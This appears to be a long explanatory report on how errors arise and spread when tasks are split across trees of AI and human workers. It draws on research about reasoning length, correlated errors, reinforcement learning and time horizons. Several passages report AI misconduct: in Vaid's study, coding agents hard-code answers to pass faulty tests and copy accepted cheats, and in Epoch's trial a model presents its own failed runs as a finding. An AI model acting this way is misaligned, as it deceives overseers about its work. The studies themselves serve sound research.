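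Self-conditioning may also be common outside such tests. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a household simulation). These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a given step in such tasks was a mistake.

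### Which step errors survive

Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately to find the source of the errors. Models were almost perfect at each alone, even over many turns. Accuracy slowly declined when they had to add each new number to a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up. Most of the errors came from keeping track of the total.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) extended this by scoring three abilities at once over 400 steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record containing a short code and two numbers. It had to state the number of records seen so far, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model ran with reasoning switched off, and its own answers stayed in its context throughout each of the 20 runs.

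Copying and adding produced errors on about 0.4–0.5% of steps, with no clear increase over time. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The additional errors were missed repeats from at least 150 records back and new codes wrongly marked as repeats, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The model did not get worse at spotting codes that had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier.

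The previously perfect counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, while copying and adding were hardly affected. Relevant text could also make the counter fail. Listing the codes already seen cut duplicate errors to about a quarter in one set of runs, but the counter failed every time.

A further test suggests this happened because the model was adding one to the last number it had written, without separately tracking its position. When Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts to a value ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A correct reminder before every later record corrected the counter within two steps. Such reminders also prevented counter errors when the irrelevant text was present. None of 20 runs failed, compared with 15 without reminders and 19 with neutral filler of the same length.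 A single reminder was less reliable, and the counter never recovered in 5 of 15 runs.

For a decomposition tree, this favours including in each node's instructions any value that must be preserved, and leaving out material the node does not need. The reminders in the experiment were always correct, but a parent node's may not be. Serval tested one family of models on an artificial task with reasoning off, so the results can't show whether a reasoning model's counter would fail in the same way.

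The MD5 experiment, which did use a reasoning model, showed a similar weakness. In one version, Pai and Xian replaced the arithmetic tools with further calls to gpt-oss-120b, creating a small tree in which one node carried the four numbers and many others did the sums. A typical arithmetic error was subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³². The arithmetic nodes often detected this themselves, and a majority vote over three samples corrected most of the errors they missed. But the node above them still sometimes passed on a wrong number or put the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, and the run then failed even if all the arithmetic had been corrected.

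Some of these errors recur at the same place. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and no successful run did. This looks like a shared error, the kind that voting is least effective at removing.

Voting was also a poor substitute for reasoning. Sinha and colleagues sampled many answers per turn from Gemma3-12B without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as one reasoned answer, but taking the majority answer improved results only marginally. They tried this on only one fairly small model, but the voting formula may explain the result. Without reasoning, models usually failed at even two additions in a turn, and a majority vote can't pick a right answer that hardly any sample contains. In the MD5 runs, by contrast, each sample included reasoning before the answer and was usually right.

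### Why several small choices can beat one large one

Written steps give a model more sequential computation, and they may also make a task easier to learn. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* that a series of small choices is easier to learn than one large choice. For example, a model asked for (2 + 2) × (5 + 4) can pick 36 directly from all the plausible answers, or it can first write 4 × 9, which leaves far fewer plausible answers.

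Suppose a model has to choose among m options after training on D examples, and its inputs vary in d independent ways. The argument for how often it errs has three steps:

1. Each option has D/m examples. The more options there are, the further a new input tends to lie from the nearest example with the same answer. This distance grows as (m/D)^(1/d).
2. More options also crowd closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply between neighbouring inputs. The required sharpness grows as m^(1/d).
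3. The error is at most proportional to the product of the two, m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d).

An image classifier followed this pattern when the researchers varied the number of categories, as long as the categories were meaningful. With random groupings, the number made little difference.

Now suppose a question has N possible answers, and the model reaches one through n choices among m options each, so that m^n = N. The chance of going wrong somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at each choice, which is proportional to n × m^(2/d). For 4,096 possible answers and d = 4, the formula gives:

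| How the model reaches the answer | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 1 choice among 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 choices among 64 | 16 |
| 3 choices among 16 | 12 |
| 4 choices among 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 choices among 4 | 12 |
| 12 choices among 2 | 17 |

Error falls steeply at first, because each choice becomes much easier. It then rises again, because further splitting barely simplifies the choices but still adds opportunities to go wrong. The best number of options per choice is e^(d/2), about 7.4 in this example.

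Nadgir and colleagues treat longer thinking as a longer route to the same set of answers, with several paths leading to each one, which has the same effect as moving down the table. Longer thinking helps when the steps are too large and hurts when they are already small enough. For example, doubling the length of the chain helps a model that would otherwise make two choices among 64 options each, but hurts one that already makes six choices among 4 options each. The error is lowest at (2/d) × ln N steps, and more thinking cannot reduce it further.

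Small networks trained on artificial logic puzzles behaved roughly as predicted. The evidence from language models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues used prompts to vary how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 wrote on maths problems, from only the important steps to a double check of every step. Errors were usually lowest at an intermediate length, but the hardest group of AIME problems had no clear best length. The prompts also changed how the models worked, and neither model is a reasoning model. The researchers accept that these tests do not settle whether a best length exists, and they expect the theory to hold for models trained by reinforcement learning too.

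The optimum is also hard to calculate for a real question, since N and d are usually unknown. And the theory assumes the model can already recognise the plausible next steps and only has to choose among them, so it covers a long calculation better than a problem that depends on an idea the model never considers.

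## Errors that remain or grow when a node reasons longer

Longer reasoning corrects many slips, but it does not reduce every kind of error, and it can introduce mistakes that a quick answer would have avoided. *BeyondBench* (2025) compared 500 failures by ordinary models with 500 by reasoning models. The ordinary models usually went wrong while setting up the problem or in the first few steps. The reasoning models set it up correctly, carried out many steps and then lost track of the current state. Because most of such a trace is sound, a reader who skims it may find the late mistake harder to spot.

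### Distraction and wrong methods

Suppose a node receives the question "You have an apple and an orange. There is a 40% chance that the apple came from Kent. How many fruits do you have?" The answer is 2, and the percentage is irrelevant. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models 2,500 such questions, each with one to five distracting statements.

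The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The controlled version set the thinking budget directly. The natural version had each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter traces with its longer ones. The controlled version is better evidence that extra thinking causes errors, since in the natural version a model may think longer because it is already confused.

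With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost perfect. Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% accuracy to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both the controlled and natural versions. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Opus 4 dropped to about 80% in the controlled version, while o3 became more accurate with more reasoning. The differences between these models, all of which now have successors, suggest that the weakness depends on how a model was trained.

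The traces help explain the errors, because they show that models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Restricting each node's context offers some protection, but not if the parent copies an entire document, such as a house survey, into every node.

A worker can also choose the wrong method because a question looks familiar. For example, the answer to "Among the n people in a room, the chance that at least two share a birthday is 50.7%. How many rooms are there?" is 1, but the question resembles the birthday paradox. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 trivial questions that imitated famous paradoxes. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets rose, and their traces often began by naming the paradox. o3 did better when extra distractors disguised the puzzle, which suggests that recognising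 it contributed to the errors.

Sometimes the worker relies on the wrong evidence. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades poorly. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. Adding 8 or 16 students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected the problem. A parent node could likewise include a few solved examples with a subquestion that calls for judgement.

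### Abandoned answers and answers to a different question

Suppose a worker is asked who lives in the middle of three houses in a row. Ana, Ben and Cleo each live in one, Ben has the first, and Cleo does not live next door to him. Cleo must have the third house, so the answer is Ana. A worker that keeps reasoning after that may reconsider what "next door" means, try arrangements that the clues already rule out, and finally answer Cleo.

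Gema and colleagues tested larger puzzles of this kind, with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. In the shortest traces, models worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, they often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed deductions they had already made. Models had 16,000 tokens, and even the largest grid needs only about 6,400 if all goes well, so the budget was not the limit.

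Longer traces were clearly less accurate in the natural version, but the controlled version gave mixed results. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its budget grew. Self-doubt may therefore be partly a symptom of a solution that has already gone wrong. Either way, an unusually long answer can be a warning sign, and Meyerson and colleagues discarded overlong answers in their million-move puzzle.

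A worker can also answer more than its subquestion. Suppose the worker finding the area of the four walls in the paint example also has the sizes of the door and window. It may guess that the area is for buying paint, subtract the door and window, and return 30 square metres instead of 35. Its parent then subtracts the same 5 square metres again, and the root orders 5 litres instead of 6, even though every calculation was correct.

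The evidence for this error is indirect. Gema and colleagues did not test for it, but the tendency to use everything in the prompt would encourage it. Withholding the door and window sizes would prevent it, as would telling the worker not to subtract the openings. However, restricting context can hide a false premise in the subquestion. For example, a worker asked for the area of a skylight cannot detect that the room has none if it isn't given a description of the room.

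### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a part that repeats from sample to sample and a part that varies:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper calls variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. Here are two imaginary workers who repeatedly estimate the wall area of 35:

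| Worker | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 31 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
| Slow | 34 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The slow worker has less bias and less variance, but it scores as more incoherent. Averaging four answers divides the variance by four and does not change the bias. This cuts the slow worker's error from 5 to 2 (60%), but the quick worker's only from 25 to 18.25 (27%).

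Hägele and colleagues measured this split in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities. Variance made up more of the models' error where they reasoned longer or took more actions.

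Those were also the harder questions, so the researchers next compared samples of the same question, split at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, meaning that its errors were more scattered.

Raising the thinking budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance in every model except Sonnet 4. A trace that is long for its question suggests that another sample might come out differently, whereas a larger budget may let the model correct itself. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change.

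The paper also concluded more broadly that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Critics objected mainly to this conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, argued that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the experiments do not settle the conclusion, and focused on the comparison that groups questions by length of reasoning. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, told a critic that AI companies work hard to lower the overall error rate but do not optimise how it divides into bias and variance. As the imaginary workers above show, the overall error rate can fall sharply while the share due to variance rises.

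*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepted the measurements but argued that they combine failures with different causes and fixes. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, pointed out that answers can vary without any failure of reasoning, since a question may have several reasonable readings or the model may have no preference among the options. They wrote 175 questions to avoid both problems and sampled each model 20 times per question. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Graham and colleagues also reported that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend when applied to the raw data behind the *Hot Mess* paper.

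The test detects only glaring contradictions, so it can't show that these models are consistent on hard problems. But ambiguity matters in trees because one node writes the questions that others answer. If half the samples give 35 for "the area of the walls" and half give 30, the difference may come only from whether they count the door and window. A vote would select the more common reading, which may not be the one the parent intended.

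### Whether reasoning makes errors more alike

A vote also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose eight workers estimate the wall area and only three get the right answer, 35. The right answer still wins if the other five say 12, 12, 17.5, 30 and 34, but it loses if four of them say 12.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

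C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

It is 0.1 for the first group of wrong answers above and 0.6 for the second.

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in size and training too, which makes it hard to say what reasoning itself changes. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. Each model answered every problem eight times. The results for the 32-billion-parameter version were:

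| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, 10 options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index also rose on all five benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter version. When Althoubi compared only problems that gave both modes trouble, the index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. This is evidence against the explanation that the index rose only because reasoning solved the easier problems and left those with a tempting wrong answer. The AMC result is the least certain, because few AMC problems produced repeated errors.

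This result and the finding that errors scatter more in long traces can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. If a model gives the right answer in half its samples and the same wrong answer in the other half, its answers vary a great deal, but its wrong answers always match. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter.

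Reasoning makes wrong answers more similar, which can make voting less effective, but it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Voting on those problems depends most on the wrong answers differing from one another. Across eight models, voting over eight samples on MATH-500 removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, with or without reasoning. Voting therefore still helps a reasoning node, but the mistakes that survive are more likely to be ones that many samples agree on.

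Weighting votes by confidence did not solve this. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. In one model, answers given a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. Althoubi also cites work in which reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply.

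Mixing different models at a node may be a limited remedy, because different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards and a set of job applications. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

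Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. The study can't show that reasoning training causes this, since accurate models differ from weaker ones in many ways. Still, a tree builder who picks the two best models for a node may be choosing two that share many mistakes.

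Estimates from other tasks vary:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated rough quantities. At that level, 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.7 independent ones. For repeated estimates from the same model, the correlation was 0.91, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.1.
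- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 in which everyday calculations five models got right, and concluded that they shared their failures only partly.
- *CGBench* (2025) found that reasoning models gave very similar answers to questions in clinical genetics, although models in general often missed in different ways.

Mixing models therefore helps somewhat, but counting each one as an independent vote would greatly overstate the benefit.

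### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of answers?

Reinforcement learning rewards the solutions that a model already finds, so it might make the model repeat them and stop trying others. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' *pass@k* before and after such training. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

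Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on one attempt at maths, programming and visual problems, but the original models overtook them as attempts increased. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it, given 128 attempts. The original model was also fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. Learning from a stronger model's traces, by contrast, did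 extend what a model could solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that original models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, with another language model as the judge. By that measure, the trained model beat the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading solutions by hand. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest elementary maths problems that an original model solved. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the whole pattern, though they may matter more on harder problems.

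Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted that the range narrows but blamed wasted training. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is nearly certain to solve it within 256. Further practice on that problem can't extend the model's range, but it does reinforce the model's favourite solutions. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. They compared it with GRPO, a common training method, on MATH-500:

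| Attempts allowed | Original model | After GRPO | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

They also found that ordinary training let the model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reported a similar net loss. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, a small Qwen3 model that had solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 attempts solved all of them after training in stages. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range of problems a model can solve may shrink at some stages of training and expand at others.

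Narrowing is therefore common but not inevitable. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are only weak evidence of how much the largest models have narrowed.

The effect on a tree depends on how a node chooses among its samples. If the node takes a vote, a correct answer that appears in 2% of samples won't win unless almost every wrong answer is different. In the example, training makes a vote much more reliable on problem A and almost no less reliable on problem B. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that some trained models improve under majority voting even when pass@k does not. Rare answers matter when a node can identify a correct one, for instance by running tests on a program. Such a node can benefit from 256 varied attempts, and it does worse if training has removed the one that worked.

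If Wen and colleagues are right, some of those lost attempts had little value, because a parent that also checks the reasoning would have rejected them. If Chen and colleagues are right, developers could keep the variety by changing how they train models, with some loss of accuracy on a single attempt.

### Errors that spread between workers

In the cases so far, workers have made the same mistakes because they resemble one another, but they can also copy mistakes they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in programming agents given a faulty test. In the paint example, such a test might expect a program to report 36 square metres of wall when the correct answer is 35, so a correct program fails. An honest agent submits the correct program anyway or reports the faulty test, while a cheating agent adds a special rule that returns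 36 for that room, although its instructions forbid this.

Most of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, at medium reasoning effort. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's submissions. Among agents who saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. These agents cheated even though they could reason first, and in their reasoning they often cited the acceptance as permission. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

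Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. This is another reason, besides the harm done by wrong drafts, for a parent node not to show a rejected answer to the next worker.

Isolated nodes are less exposed to cheating by other agents because a worker does not see what its neighbours have done. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. The difference was smaller when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with 39% cheating after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

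Instructions can lead a worker to cheat even when it is isolated from other workers. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat. Among agents with an empty record who weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. A parent that sends the same careless wording to every node can therefore cause the same error across the tree, even if the workers have no contact.

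Isolation also blocks useful messages. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team's chat, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84, provided the system had not already accepted the cheat. In a tree, a worker that finds a bad test can tell only its parent, which then has to warn the other nodes or correct the test before they start.

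## Model workers compared with human workers

Isolation also caused problems in trees of human workers. In the earliest experiments, people worked on small pieces of a problem for a few minutes each, with mixed results, and some researchers took this as a warning about decomposition in general. Whether the warning applies to reasoning models depends on why the people struggled, for example, whether they had no time left after reading the notes or chose the wrong method.

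### Ten-minute relays

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the iterated amplification paper, proposed a game called *relay programming*. An organiser emails a hard programming problem to a player, who works on it for ten minutes and then writes the email the next player receives. This repeats with new players until somebody solves the problem.

One of Shlegeris's examples is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. He expected to make little progress on it in ten minutes, but was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours. In a relay, the first player might list three approaches, ask for a report on each, and leave instructions for whoever reads the reports. The players pass on a list of subtasks, much as workers in a tree do, but unlike those workers, they may read everything that came before if they have time.

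Ought ran relays in which people worked for ten minutes each and then passed their code to the next person. The players solved some problems, but much less efficiently than one person would have. In the mathematics relay, one player sometimes opened a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and a few times spent the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes included a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Fixing a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

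A short calculation shows how much the reading matters. Suppose one person could solve a problem in W minutes. Each turn lasts T minutes, and a new player needs r of them to catch up. A turn then adds T − r minutes of work, so the relay needs W/(T − r) turns and takes T/(T − r) times as long as one person. For a five-hour problem:

| Minutes needed to catch up | Total time, ten-minute turns | Total time, one-hour turns |
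|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 5 | 10 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 8 | 25 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 10 | never finishes | 6 hours |

Real relays do worse than this because players also need time to write notes, and the notes get longer. Some players partly remedied this by writing in the shared document that certain turns should be used only to tidy it.

The table suggests that a relay can fail with ten-minute turns and work well with hour-long ones. Shlegeris had guessed that ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns fairly easy. He also expected the difficulty to depend on the task. He thought building the visible part of a web application might take less than twice as long in ten-minute pieces, but he doubted that any number of copies of him could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French that way.

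A language model reads ten pages in seconds. Measured in time, r is therefore close to zero for a model worker, although the tokens still cost money.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2020, Ought tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it.

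Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes. None of them saw the review. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely, so one bad step could get the claim rejected.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim had nothing to go on. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when participants had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. Adding evidence helped:

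| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. It chose the rule separately for each column, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of acceptances correct. The 55% in the first column is only four points above what rejecting every claim would have scored. The deepest trees gave 34 correct verdicts and the middle ones 33, and Ought reported no significant difference between them.

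The judges disagreed widely, so accuracy depended on the rule used to combine their judgments. The rule that gave 69% accuracy relied on roughly the most sceptical judge at each step. A deep tree collected about 32 judgments, and one judge whose confidence in a step was well below 23% could reject the whole argument. When Ought used the median judge and required 75% confidence, accuracy fell to 55%.

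Ought also examined the nine false claims accepted under an intermediate rule. In eight of them, judges overlooked missing evidence. For instance, one claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the two were connected. The reviewer was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge who reasons for longer may well notice such a gap.

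Other mistakes happened because judges could see only part of the review. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotes describing them as "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were adults, but the clues were scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character quote. A better judge would still lack those clues if shown only the same quotes instead of the whole review, which was about 5,000 characters long.

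The same rule also rejected twelve true claims, and errors by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of those. A tree of excellent judges would inherit these errors. Because the experts had read the whole review, the study left open the harder question of whether workers who each see only part of it could have found a good split.

### Measuring a node in human working time

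Models and people in a tree are easier to compare when both are measured in the same unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and its *80% time horizon* as the shorter length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. Both describe how hard the task is for people, and the model is usually several times faster.

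METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who set the times have about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior knowledge of the particular project, so they are a reasonable match for workers in a tree, who also start with only what the node gives them. METR doesn't count work as a single task if it can be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. The horizon therefore measures how large a node a model can handle, and a tree of such nodes might handle much more work.

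METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's 50% horizon is h, the curve can take the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR's risk report of May 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises, put the best public models of February and March at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. The second figure is an eighth of the first, which gives b = 2/3. A ten-minute task is 1/72 of 12 hours, so the curve predicts that such a model succeeds on about 95% of them. The same calculation works for GPT-5, whose horizons in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*:

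| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted success on ten-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 89% |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 h | about 1.5 h | 95% |

METR thought companies' internal models had probably already reached time horizons of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. Companies have since released stronger public models.

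The ten-minute node used in the human experiments is therefore well within the reach of current models, at least in software. By mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 already had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. But if each node succeeds 95% of the time, 40 nodes will all succeed only 13% of the time. The curve implies a 99% horizon of 44 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 44-second figure is best treated as an illustration that a long 50% horizon does not imply near-perfect work on short tasks.

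The curve may also be wrong for tasks of this length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold. The standard curve predicts 98% success at 2 minutes and 89% at 30, and Fithian's result suggests the true figures are closer together.

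Estimates for long tasks are very uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 61 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and explains that the range is wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long humans would take on them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Metavert reports that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

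The human measurements also have problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. Neither adjustment changes the comparison with a ten-minute node much. The low end of METR's range for the 80% horizon was 50 minutes, and dividing this by 2.3 still leaves more than 20 minutes.

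The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Another attempt is useful only on the tasks with mixed results. For someone building a tree, knowing which of these groups a node belongs to is more useful than knowing the exact horizon.

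### Work that needs judgement

METR's tasks have success criteria that a program can check, and models do worse on tasks without such criteria. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some abilities remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ought's judges did similar work, so replacing them with models would not necessarily improve the tree.

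Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. The first round used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of the six models got about as much context as a new employee would, one attempt per task and no human help. The top models met 65% of the criteria on average.

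*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In the first round, the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output from that round if a person had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

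In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. This mistake would be a particular problem in a tree, because a parent node that received only the finding would have little reason to doubt it.

Epoch's results are also somewhat encouraging for splitting work, because models did best on clearly defined coding and data analysis, the kind of task a good split tries to produce at its leaves. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Deciding what a graphic should communicate was much harder. The same model put so much into one graphic that its message got lost, while a human designer drew a simple chart. If this pattern holds in trees, the weak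 points will be the nodes that divide the question and combine the answers.

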